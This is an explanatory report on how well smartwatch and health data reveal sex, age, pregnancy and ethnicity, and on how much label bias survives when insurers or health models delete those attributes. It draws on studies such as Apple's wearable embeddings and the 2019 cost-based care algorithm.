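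### Apple's behavioural model

Erturk and colleagues at Apple recovered both sex and age far more accurately by fitting linear probes to the embeddings of a model they built in 2025. They split the data by participant, so nobody in the test set had contributed to training. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the weekly mean and standard deviation of each of the 27 measurements, and to embeddings of the raw signal from the watch's optical pulse sensor.

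| Input to the probe | Sex (AUROC) | Age (average error) | Pregnancy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly means and standard deviations | 0.931 | 7.9 years | 0.804 |
| Behavioural embedding | 0.999 | 3.7 years | 0.864 |
| Pulse-sensor embedding | 0.997 | 2.9 years | 0.873 |
| Both embeddings | 0.999 | 2.5 years | 0.921 |

By the same conversion as before, the AUROC of 0.931 from simple weekly summaries corresponds to classifying about 85% of people correctly, and 0.999 to about 99%. Half of the participants were between 30 and 49 years old, so guessing the same middle age for everyone would be wrong by about 11 or 12 years on average. The simple averages reduce that error by about a third, and the behavioural embedding reduces it by about two-thirds.

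For stable traits, Erturk and colleagues averaged each participant's data over all available weeks, about 94 per person on average. The insurer in our example has only one week per customer, so it should expect lower accuracy.

Apple's training method probably makes the model's embeddings more revealing. The method, contrastive learning, makes embeddings of different weeks from the same person more alike and embeddings of different people less alike. Sex and age help with this task because they differ between people but change little or not at all from week to week. When Erturk and colleagues instead trained a model to fill in hidden parts of the data, its embeddings predicted age with an average error of 6.4 years, compared with 4.1 to 6.2 years for the contrastive models in their early experiments.

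An AUROC of 0.999 also seems too high to come from behaviour alone. A model that added up independent features, each differing between men and women by 0.3 standard deviations, would need more than 200 of them to reach it. Some of Apple's measurements, or some combinations of them, must separate the sexes much more sharply than that.

Calculated columns are a likely source of information about age and sex. Erturk and colleagues warn of possible "label leakage" because some of the model's inputs come from algorithms that explicitly use age and sex. They consider this acceptable because they predict age and sex mainly to check the quality of the embeddings. They do not name these inputs, but Apple's resting-energy figure is one, and the estimate of aerobic fitness may be another.

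The paper does not show how much these columns contribute. Erturk and colleagues compared nine combinations of model architecture and data format, and the two training methods, but never removed an input and tested again how well sex and age could be predicted. Their closest test measured how well the embedding predicts the weekly average of each input. It explained 93% of the variation in aerobic fitness, 90% in body mass and 87% in step length, but only 35% in resting energy. Resting energy could still help reveal sex and age, because the embedding may have kept the part that depends on them and lost the rest.

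Calculated columns do not fully explain these results. The pulse-sensor model receives the raw optical signal, which does not depend on what users type into their profiles, and it still reveals sex almost perfectly and age better than the behavioural model does. Apple researchers had already used linear probes to predict age, sex and body mass index from such signals in *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023). The model in *Electrocardiographic sex index* identified sex from hospital heart tracings, or electrocardiograms (ECGs), with an AUROC of 0.947 in patients from the hospital system that supplied its training data and 0.916 in an outside collection.

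However, an insurer's table of hourly steps and calories contains no raw pulse signal. To find out how much such a table reveals through behaviour, someone would have to retrain the Apple model without resting energy and every other figure that depends on the profile. Until someone does, 0.999 is best read as the result for the full set of columns a manufacturer supplies.

### Pregnancy

Many legal systems also protect pregnancy, which a customer may not have told anyone about. Erturk and colleagues had data on 430 pregnancies among 385 participants. They labelled every week from nine months before delivery to one month after as positive. They compared these weeks with the same participants' other weeks and with data from 24,225 women under 50, so the probe could not succeed just by distinguishing women from men.

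The best model, which combined both embeddings, had an AUROC of 0.921. It ranks weeks well but would be a poor way to single out pregnant customers, because only about 1% of the test weeks were positive. If the scores followed normal curves, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-pregnancy weeks would catch about 64% of the pregnancy weeks, but only about one flagged week in eight would come from a pregnancy. An advertiser might find that accurate enough.

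The combined model's AUROC was 0.926 for White participants, 0.841 for Hispanic, 0.737 for Asian and 0.713 for Black participants. Only about 50 of the 9,897 weeks from Black participants (0.5%) were positive. A single pregnancy can contribute 43 positive weeks under the labelling rule, so those weeks may come from only one or two women.

### Recordings of people walking

Phones and watches count steps from raw recordings of movement, taken many times a second. Researchers have used these recordings to predict sex and age for over a decade. The reported accuracy depends heavily on whether the people in the test set were also in the training set.

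People can be recognised from how they move. Using only step counts, Surma and colleagues could tell whether two days of data came from the same person with an AUROC of 0.78. If a person's data appears in both the training and test sets, a model may therefore match the two and repeat the sex and age it learned for that person. Its test score would then be a poor measure of its accuracy on new people.

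Riaz, Vögele and colleagues (2015), in *One Small Step for a Man*, tried to identify sex from a single step. They attached motion sensors to 26 people, cut the recordings into steps and divided the steps at random into ten groups for cross-validation, so the same people appeared in training and testing. Accuracy for sex was 87% with a wrist sensor and 93% with a chest sensor. In a stricter test, they left out all of one person's steps at a time. Van hamme, Garofalo and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Age and Gender Prediction*, report that results were 6% to 20% lower under the stricter test, depending on the attribute and sensor position.

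Accuracy dropped even more in a later study of 86 people by Riaz, which Van hamme and colleagues also summarise. The root mean square error in predicting age rose from 3.3 to 8.2 years when the model was tested on people who were not in its training data.

Van hamme and colleagues reported their own results from a 2019 competition. They developed their models on recordings of 495 people, using different people for training and checking, and the organisers then scored the models on a separate test set. Half of the test recordings were made outside the laboratory, with the sensors in a backpack at angles the competitors did not know. The winning model got sex wrong 24% of the time, the lowest rate among the ten teams, and missed age by 5.4 years on average. The highest error rate for sex was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of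 194 cases. If that is the size, the winner classified sex correctly in only one more case than the runner-up.

More recent results look much better. Ruhan, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Using Wearable Sensors for Sex Classification and Age Estimation from Walking Patterns*, report 94% accuracy for sex and an *R*² of 0.83 for age, meaning their model explained 83% of the variation in age. They used waist-sensor recordings of 744 people aged 2 to 78, split into three-second windows, each overlapping the next by half.

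There is good reason to doubt that this accuracy would hold for new people. Ruhan and colleagues call their test set "unseen", but do not say that the people in it were absent from the training set. The training set has 6,339 windows and the test set 2,717, which is a 70/30 split to the nearest window. Splitting by person would be unlikely to give such an exact ratio, because people contribute different numbers of windows. If the researchers split by window, many test windows shared half of their recording with a training window.

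The best model for age adds to the doubt because it was a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a person's age from the most similar examples in its training data. If those examples include other windows from the same walk, the model can copy the age recorded for them. The next-best model, of a different type, had an *R*² of only 0.73. Accuracy for sex was also as high as 88% among children aged 1 to 10, even though Ruhan and colleagues describe boys and girls of that age as walking very similarly.

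The paper is more useful for showing which features differ between the sexes. Men took a step every 467 milliseconds on average and women every 433, because men generally have longer strides. Over 15 seconds of steady walking, men would take about 32 steps and women about 35. The gap in step time is about 0.46 standard deviations, enough by itself for an AUROC of 0.63. This difference in rhythm may explain why splitting the week into bouts helped Surma and colleagues predict sex. A bout shows the rhythm of someone's walking, while a window of several hours mixes it with long periods of sitting.

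For people who were not in the training data, the most reliable published results from movement data alone are an AUROC of 0.78 from step counts and about 76% accuracy from raw recordings. Both studies used small training sets, with far less data per person than Apple's 94 weeks.

### Ethnicity

Apple has the data to test whether its model reveals ethnicity, because participants reported their own and the training cohort included about 9,000 Black and 11,000 Asian people. Erturk and colleagues use this data to compare the accuracy of health predictions between groups, but they do not report a probe that predicts ethnicity. Apple's 2023 paper on pulse and ECG signals used race as an input to a comparison model and did not try to predict it.

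*Passive wearable physiology tracks a state-level material-hardship gradient in resting heart rate* (2026) uses a consumer panel in which about 98% of recordings come from the Apple Watch. The panel has no data on race, ethnicity or skin tone, so the researchers could not test whether the optical sensor works differently on darker skin. It is also unknown whether sensor errors reveal ethnicity in such data.

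The All of Us programme has both Fitbit records and ethnicity labels. *Analysis of Physical Activity Using Wearable Health Technology in US Adults* used data from 13,947 of its participants, including 11,109 White, 684 Black and 430 Asian or Pacific Islander people. With those numbers, cross-validation could measure an AUROC for distinguishing Black from White participants to within about 0.02 if the true value were near 0.5. That is precise enough to detect whether Fitbit data reveals ethnicity even weakly, although 684 people are too few to train a complex model.

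The small number of Black participants partly reflects who owns a Fitbit. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* reports that, compared with White participants in All of Us, the odds of owning one were 62% lower for Black participants and 13% higher for Asian participants. Black owners may therefore be less typical of Black Americans than White owners are of White Americans, and a classifier trained on owners could fail on customers whose insurer gave them the device.

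The claim that steps and sleep reveal ethnicity is mainly an inference from group averages. For example, the AUROC of 0.71 for telling White from Black adults by their sleep comes from a formula, not from testing a classifier on new people. The claim that food logs reveal ethnicity is also an inference.

Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight* describes a study of whether AI can tell from an ECG, or heart tracing, if someone identifies as Black or White. According to the paper's title, deep learning identified differences between healthy people in the two groups, and non-genetic factors determine those differences. An older study, *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), examined whether racial variation in the ECG affects a model that detects a weakly pumping heart. Both studies concern ECGs, which record the shape of each heartbeat, unlike the hourly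 heart rates in an insurer's table.

Medical records can also reveal ethnicity. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, used neural networks to fill in missing race and ethnicity from patients' disease histories more accurately than competing methods did. An insurer that adds past diagnoses to its watch data would also be adding information about ethnicity.

The most striking results come from medical images. Deep-learning models have predicted patients' race from chest X-rays with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, and from chest CT scans with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.96, including on images from other institutions. These findings are weak evidence about wearables, although people sometimes cite them as a reason to expect that any rich health data will reveal race. An X-ray shows the body in much more detail than a week of step counts does.

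Some medical images reveal sex and age much better than race. *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography* (2022) trained models on ultrasound videos of the heart from two hospital systems, Stanford and Cedars-Sinai. The Stanford model identified sex with an AUROC of 0.93 on Stanford patients and 0.85 on Cedars-Sinai patients, and its average error for age was 7.4 and 9.3 years, respectively. Race was much harder to identify, with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.60 for a model trained on about 151,000 Cedars-Sinai videos. The published version, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, adds that race predictions did not carry over well between institutions.

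They also showed how a model can seem to detect race without any direct sign of it. They built training sets in which race and sex were correlated to different degrees, for example by including many more women in one racial group than in another. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.57 to 0.84 across these sets because the model was using sex, which is easy to see in a heart scan, as a stand-in for race. Varying the racial mix barely changed the AUROC for sex, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

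A model can use similar shortcuts in watch data, such as the link in All of Us between ethnicity and how participants got their Fitbit. Ruling these out would require comparing people of different ethnicities who are similar in age, sex and how they got their device, then repeating the comparison in a separately recruited group.

A model that relies on a shortcut can harm customers, but the effect may disappear or reverse when it scores a different group of people. A company therefore cannot assume that a leakage figure from someone else's data applies to its own.

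## How much bias survives when the attribute is deleted

A high AUROC shows that someone could recover a deleted attribute, but it doesn't measure how much bias remains. In a linear model, if label bias lowers every woman's recorded outcome by a fixed amount, the fraction of that reduction that remains after sex is deleted is exactly *R*², the share of the variation in sex that the remaining features explain. This fraction can be as little as 3% for average daily steps and more than 80% for the richest smartwatch data.

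### The surviving share of a penalty

Suppose an insurer wants to predict heart risk on a 100-point scale, and the recorded outcome, *Y*, follows this equation:

*Y* = *bX* + *gA* + noise

*X* represents the features, such as daily steps, and *b* is their true effect on risk. *A* is 1 for women and 0 for men, and *g* is the penalty that label bias produces. If doctors miss heart disease more often in women, so that a woman's recorded risk is 10 points lower than an equally sick man's, *g* is −10. A model trained with sex as an input subtracts those 10 points from every woman's score.

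Now the insurer deletes *A* and fits a linear regression on *X* alone. The regression looks for the weights that give the smallest squared error, and it can still reduce its error by guessing who is a woman. Call its best linear guess *Â*. The true *A* is this guess plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with *X*, so the regression can do nothing with the remainder. The fitted model is therefore:

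*Ŷ* = *bX* + *gÂ*

The average scores of women and men differ by *b* times the gap in *X*, plus *g* times the gap in *Â*. For an attribute coded 0 and 1, the gap in any quantity between the two groups is its covariance with *A* divided by the variance of *A*. The covariance of *Â* with *A* is just the variance of *Â*, because the remainder is uncorrelated with the guess. The gap in *Â* is then Var(*Â*) / Var(*A*), which is the definition of *R*². This gives:

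Surviving penalty = *g* × *R*²

Deleting sex removes the gap due to the penalty if the features contain no linear information about sex (*R*² = 0), but leaves the gap unchanged if they determine sex completely (*R*² = 1).

### An example with steps

Suppose half the insurer's customers are men, who average 8,000 steps a day, and half are women, who average 7,000, with a standard deviation of 3,000 within each group. The gap between the groups contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000² = 250,000 to the variance of steps, out of a total of 3,000² + 250,000 = 9,250,000. *R*² is therefore 0.027, and about 3% of the penalty survives. On average, the model lowers women's scores relative to men's by 0.27 points instead of 10.

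The penalty affects the scores through the weight on steps. Suppose every extra 1,000 steps a day is actually associated with 2 points less risk. In this example, women walk less and their recorded risks are artificially low, which makes walking less look slightly less dangerous than it is. The model therefore subtracts only 1.73 points per 1,000 steps.

The model applies that weight to everyone, so people lose more points the more their data looks like a typical woman's. A man who walks 3,000 steps a day gets an *Â* of 0.62, and the model takes 6.2 points off his score. A woman who walks 12,000 steps loses 3.8. If the insurer uses the scores to offer heart checks, a bias in how doctors diagnose women makes the man more likely than the woman to miss out.

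Most of the original 10-point error is now shared between women and men. Half the customers are women, so the average recorded risk is 5 points too low, and the model reproduces that average. Women's scores end up 5.14 points too low and men's 4.86. This shared error is harmless if the insurer offers checks to the riskiest tenth of customers, because it barely changes the ranking. With a fixed cut-off, such as a score of 20, some men miss checks they would have been offered if the model had included sex.

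### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call this distortion omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the features correlated with that variable absorb part of its effect. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces this explanation of proxies back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission.

*Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) gives an invented example about pay. Salaries are 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, but immigrants get 500 less than natives with the same education. When a data scientist leaves out ethnicity and fits a regression to ten people, the predicted salary is 602 plus 128 for each year of education. The five immigrants average 4 years of education and the five natives 6.6, so part of the penalty for being an immigrant becomes a penalty for having little schooling, which also lowers the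 predicted salaries of natives with little schooling.

Whether deletion amplifies discrimination, as Žliobaitė concludes is likely, depends on what the model is compared with. In the original data, natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average. Education accounts for 260 of that gap, and the other 500 is discrimination. The model without ethnicity predicts a gap of 333, which is 73 more than education explains. It therefore keeps about 15% of the discrimination, which matches the *R*² for predicting ethnicity from education in this data. The model is still unfair to immigrants, but much less so than one that uses ethnicity and reproduces the original salaries.

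The distortion can be hard to see in the model's weights. If two columns contain the same information, ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, may give each of them half the weight it would give to one alone. Deleting one column because it looks suspicious may then just move its weight to the other.

Omitted-variable bias can also occur when the labels are fair. If a model lacks information that matters for the outcome and differs between men and women, it can use signs of a person's sex as a substitute. Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", may be an example. People usually blame biased hiring records, but *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Islev, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) points out that missing job-relevant features could have had the same effect.

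### From AUROC to surviving bias

The formula needs *R*², but studies of leakage usually report AUROC. The two can be converted if the model's guess of the attribute follows a normal curve with the same spread in each group. For groups of equal size:

*R*² = *z*² / (*z*² + 2)

Here *z* is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the AUROC. The table applies this to three of the AUROCs for sex from "How accurately sex, age and ethnicity have been recovered".

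| Features | AUROC for sex | Penalty surviving in a linear model | Penalty surviving in an ideal flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of step counts | 0.78 | 23% | 24% |
| Weekly summaries of 27 Apple measurements | 0.93 | 52% | 58% |
| Apple's behavioural embedding | 0.999 | 83% | 96% |

The last column is for a model that can learn curved relationships, which can replace *Â* with the actual probability that a person is a woman, given the features. When the features are very revealing, that probability is close to 0 or 1 for almost everyone, while a straight-line guess still overshoots for some people and undershoots for others. Deleting sex from the insurer's data would therefore remove about three-quarters of the penalty if the data held only step counts, but almost none of it if a neural network could use everything the watch supplies.

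The share of the penalty that survives also depends on group size, because *R*² depends on it even though AUROC does not. At an AUROC of 0.93, a linear model keeps 28% of the penalty if the penalised group makes up 10% of customers, and 52% if the groups are equal in size. Deletion therefore protects a small ethnic minority more than it protects women, if the penalty is the same and the data is equally revealing about both.

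These percentages rest on several assumptions:

- The features have the same linear effect on the outcome in both groups.
- The penalty is the same for every member of the group, whatever their other features.
- The noise is unrelated to both the features and the attribute.
- The training set is large, and the model scores the same kind of people it was trained on.

The second assumption is probably the least realistic. For example, doctors may miss heart disease mainly in young women, in which case the penalty depends on age as well as sex. The percentages also describe gaps in average scores, and the gap in who gets a heart check may be larger or smaller, depending on how many people score near the cut-off.

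### An experiment with a known penalty

Islev and colleagues tested a version of this result on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct and added a bias of known size, raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points each. They then trained a regression to predict the biased scores from embeddings of the CVs, essays, transcripts and reference letters, leaving gender out of the inputs.

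To measure the scoring model's bias, the researchers used a language model to rewrite each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and other cues, and compared the predicted scores. The scoring model reproduced about 91% of the added bias. A probe identified the applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.996. The ideal flexible model in the table would also reproduce 91% at that AUROC, but the match is partly luck, because changing the cues in one application is not quite the same as comparing real men with real women. When the added bias was largest, the top fifth of applicants by predicted score included almost no women.

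The researchers then hid the gender cues before creating the embeddings, for example by replacing "he" with "they". The AUROC fell only to 0.812. For two groups of equal size, that would still leave about 28% of a penalty in a linear model.

The experiment also produced a case of omitted-variable bias. When Islev and colleagues trained the model on the original scores, with no bias added, it scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower than the female version. The gap almost disappeared when they added detailed information about applicants' records that the embeddings had captured poorly. The model was apparently using gender as a proxy for that information.

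### When deletion creates the error

*g* can also be a correction that the model needs for accurate predictions, not only a bias that the insurer would like to remove. Suppose men and women both average 8,000 steps a day and have the same risk of heart disease, but the watch misses an average of 1,000 of the women's steps because more women than men push prams. The recorded averages are again 8,000 for men and 7,000 for women. A woman's risk is now 2 points lower than a prediction based only on her recorded steps, so *g* is −2, and a model that knows her sex can apply that correction.

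Without sex as an input, the model keeps only 3% of the correction. It scores women's risk 1.95 points higher than men's on average, although their true risks are identical. When the proxies are weak, the model can reproduce little of *g*, which is good if *g* is a bias but bad if it is a correction.

The insurer cannot tell which case applies from the steps, sexes and recorded outcomes alone, because the equation is the same in both. It needs outside evidence, such as a study that compares the watch's step counts with video, or one that tests women for heart disease whether or not a doctor suspects it.

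In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan simulated a hiring model of the second kind. In their invented data, many suitable women had less work experience than equally suitable men. A model that knew applicants' gender compensated by giving men a lower score for the same experience. Deleting gender reduced women's share of the selected applicants from 27% to 17%, although women made up about a third of all applicants. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 77% to 74%.

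The same thing happens in real health data. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted the ten-year risk of bowel cancer for 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, using self-reported family history of the disease as one input. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history and more likely to say they did not know, even though slightly more of them developed the cancer. Reporting no family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants than for White participants.

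In a model that included race, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 80% for White participants but only 2% for Black participants. The race-blind model applied a single increase of 26% to everyone. It underestimated the risk of Black participants and overestimated that of White participants. Black participants made up 69% of the cohort. They made up 74% of the higher-risk half when the model included race, but only 66% when it didn't. Including race raised AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.613, so a developer who looked only at AUROC might have seen no reason to keep it.

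*Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* found that removing race and ethnicity from a model used to select people for lung cancer screening made its risk estimates less accurate and substantially reduced the number of African Americans who were eligible.

Activity data may need a similar correction for sex. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed wrist-sensor data from 80,243 people in UK Biobank who had no heart disease at the start. *Rethinking exercise targets*, a commentary on the study, reports that meeting the usual exercise guidelines was associated with a 22% lower risk of developing heart disease in women and a 17% lower risk in men. If that difference is real, the same amount of exercise should lower a woman's predicted risk slightly more than a man's, but a model that isn't given sex has to use a figure in between for both.

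The evidence for this difference is mixed. *Developing physical Activity and Sedentary behaviour thresholds*, a study of people with heart disease, found that exercise seemed to protect women more than men against death from any cause, but less against death from heart problems. It cites earlier work in the general population that found no difference between the sexes. All of these studies are observational, so fitter people may have been healthier to begin with.

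Adding the attribute can worsen bias when the label is biased. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used synthetic insurance records modelled on those of a US programme that offered extra care to sick patients. The programme used predicted medical spending to measure how sick people were. Black patients tend to have less access to care, so less is spent on them than on equally sick White patients. When the model did not use race, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Adding race made the spending predictions equally accurate for both groups but widened this gap in chronic conditions.

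Adding race therefore helped Black patients in the cancer model and hurt them in the spending model. The cancer model had a reasonably sound label and an input that was less informative for Black patients. The spending model had a biased label, and including race made it reproduce that bias more precisely.

### What deletion leaves untouched

Deleting the attribute acts only on *gA* and leaves the part of the gap that comes from *bX*. In the original steps example, that part is 2 points, because women walk 1,000 fewer steps. It may reflect a real difference in risk. It may also reflect something an insurer should not charge people for, such as having less free time or living in a neighbourhood without pavements, and the regression scores both the same way.

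Label bias can also distort *b* itself. Suppose doctors are slow to suspect heart disease in people who get most of their exercise from housework, and most of these people are women. The records would then make housework look healthier than it is, and the model would underestimate women's risk even if the features contained no other information about sex.

Deleting an attribute also does not correct poor measurements. Heart-rate readings that are noisier on darker skin stay just as noisy after the insurer removes ethnicity from the table. The model could give noisy readings less weight if it had each person's ethnicity or, better still, the quality of each reading, but only a better sensor could restore the lost information.

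Deleting the attribute also does not fix a shortage of data on one group. If 95% of the training data comes from White customers, the model mostly learns how activity and illness are related in White people. This does little harm if the relationship is the same in other groups. If it differs, the model needs more data from those groups and some way to tell the groups apart.

### Which flaws do the most damage

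Ceccon and colleagues compared thin data with label bias in models that did not receive the protected attribute. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, and two sets of medical images. To create thin data, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training set. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. For the medical images, "favourable" meant having a condition, because a diagnosis leads to treatment. They left the test data unaltered and measured the difference between the groups in the share of favourable cases that the model correctly identified.

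Having little training data from the disadvantaged group usually made little difference to the gap. Even removing the group from training entirely widened the gap significantly in only two of eight comparisons. The gap between men and women rose from 1 to 6 percentage points for chest X-rays, and the gap for income data rose from 8 to 21.

Label bias did much more damage where the features were strong proxies for the protected attribute. The table orders the comparisons by how well a probe could recover that attribute. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last three columns show the effect of changing none, a fifth or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels.

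| Data and attribute | Probe's AUROC | No labels changed | A fifth changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Local crime rates, ethnicity | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, sex | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Credit, age | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
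| Employment, ethnicity | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, even changing every favourable label had no statistically significant effect on the gap, as we would expect from the linear formula. The bias still affected the model trained on the employment data. It identified fewer favourable cases in the advantaged group as well, just as the men in the steps example end up with scores that are too low.

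The researchers also removed features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the attribute. As the probe's AUROC fell, the same amount of label bias produced a smaller gap. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between datasets, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when a fifth of the labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. The evidence for this is weaker. Leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of eight comparisons, but most reductions were well within the variation between repeated runs.

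Having little data on one group had a small effect here, but that may not hold for smartwatches. In these datasets, the features probably predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model can learn the relationship from either one. But in the bowel cancer study, family history predicted cancer differently for Black and White participants, so a model trained only on White participants would have applied the wrong relationship to Black participants.

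### The case for attribute-blind models

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that critics have dismissed deletion too quickly. They trained pairs of models to predict income or employment, one with a protected attribute and one without it. They used two US census datasets with more than a million people each, where the attributes were sex and race, and records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers, where the attributes were gender and citizenship. They compared pairs built with logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, and pairs built with boosted decision trees, which can learn more complicated patterns.

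Deleting the attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and sometimes increased it. The gap in selection rates between groups shrank by 15% to 80%, and by around 20% for race in the census data.

This is partly because a model given the attribute can exaggerate the differences in its training data. Logistic regression adds or subtracts a fixed amount for group membership before converting the total into a probability. An adjustment that raises one person's probability from 90% to 95% would raise another's from 50% to 68%. If the cut-off is 50%, the adjustment most affects the people whose result is in doubt.

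Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with a model that predicts from education and sex whether a New Yorker earns at least $50,000. The model classified men as high earners if they had at least an associate's degree, typically a two-year qualification, but women only if they had at least a master's. It classified 48% of men and 21% of women as high earners. When sex was removed, the model applied the same standard to everyone, and the figures became 39% of men and 45% of women, because a larger share of the women had advanced degrees. Accuracy only fell from 70.0% to 69.9%, even though many classifications changed, because people near the cut-off were about as likely to earn $50,000 as not.

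Höltgen and Oliver also examined a disputed Austrian system for deciding which job seekers should get expensive training. Its model lowered women's scores for being women and again for having care duties, and would have excluded 5% of women and 3% of men as too unlikely to find work. The Austrian data was not public, so the researchers built a similar system from the Swiss records. With gender as an input, their decision trees excluded 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men. Without it, they excluded 6.1% and 4.5%, and the AUROC fell only from 0.700 to 0.697.

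By contrast, an older paper, *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), removed gender from models trained on the Adult dataset, a widely used extract from the 1994 US census, and found that the ratio between women's and men's selection rates hardly changed. This is probably because the remaining columns are strong proxies for sex. A probe recovers sex from this dataset (the income data in the table above) with an AUROC of 0.935, and one column records some people as "husband" and others as "wife".

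Some medical tools have also lost little or no accuracy when their makers removed race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower chance than White women, with no clear biological basis. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure and performed just as well. Race-neutral lung-function equations predicted respiratory illness and death about as accurately as the race-specific ones.

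These results are compatible with the bowel cancer study. Deleting an attribute does little harm when the adjustment for it was unnecessary or a direct measurement can replace it, but does more harm when the attribute was correcting for something that no other column records.

Höltgen and Oliver warn against deleting attributes by default in health, where the benefits of using an attribute may outweigh the harms, and they do not claim that deletion is enough to make a model fair. They judged fairness mainly by the gap in selection rates between groups. Shrinking that gap is reasonable for job training, but less so for heart checks if one group has more heart disease.

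## Bias measured in health models and trackers

### A care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of bias in a health model that left out race is from 2019. US hospitals and insurers were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm's inputs included age and sex but not race. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

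The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of patients above this threshold. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the last patients selected from each group were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

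The bias came from training the algorithm to predict next year's medical costs as a stand-in for how much care people needed. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An audit that only compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong, because the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995.

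Proxies for race may have helped the algorithm learn the lower spending, but they were hardly necessary, because its inputs included each patient's own past costs. Adding race made the gap in health worse in the synthetic records that Mhasawade and colleagues used, but it would probably have changed little here. Black patients cost slightly more than White patients at the median score and in the top 5%, so adding race would probably not have lowered their scores further.

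Changing the label had a much larger effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data without using race, and examined the 3% of patients that each model ranked as highest-risk.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
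| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The developer confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

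The insurer in our example would face the same problem if it trained its smartwatch model on past claims. Removing every trace of ethnicity from the watch data would not make claims a better measure of illness.

### Predicting tomorrow's steps

Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues looked for bias at each stage of building a model from step data (*Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*, 2023). They used records from 4,920 participants in MyHeart Counts, a US heart study that people joined through a phone app. Their model used a person's hourly step counts over 48 hours to predict whether the next day would be highly active. An app could use such predictions to set step goals.

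The first gaps were in the data, which had about one woman for every five men. Highly active days were less than four-fifths as common among people with diabetes, people with joint problems and non-White participants as among everyone else. For women, the ratio was close to four-fifths. Activity did not differ significantly by age, or between people with and without high blood pressure or heart disease.

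Some of the gap in step counts between men and women may come from their devices. Phones miss steps when people leave them on a desk, and only 28% of women had some records from a watch, compared with 46% of men. Devices are less likely to explain the lower step counts of non-White participants, who were slightly more likely than White participants to have watch records (41% against 36%).

The researchers then trained one model with the protected attributes and another without them. Leaving out the attributes did not reliably remove the gaps, and two other types of neural network gave nearly the same results. The gap for people with high blood pressure grew the most from the data to the model. Gaps were widest for people with diabetes who also had heart disease or were 65 or older.

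Tailoring the model to each group usually made things worse. When Yfantidou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version for people with diabetes, it predicted low activity for all of them, including the active ones. The same models also looked less biased on a test set selected so that both groups were equally active than on a realistic one.

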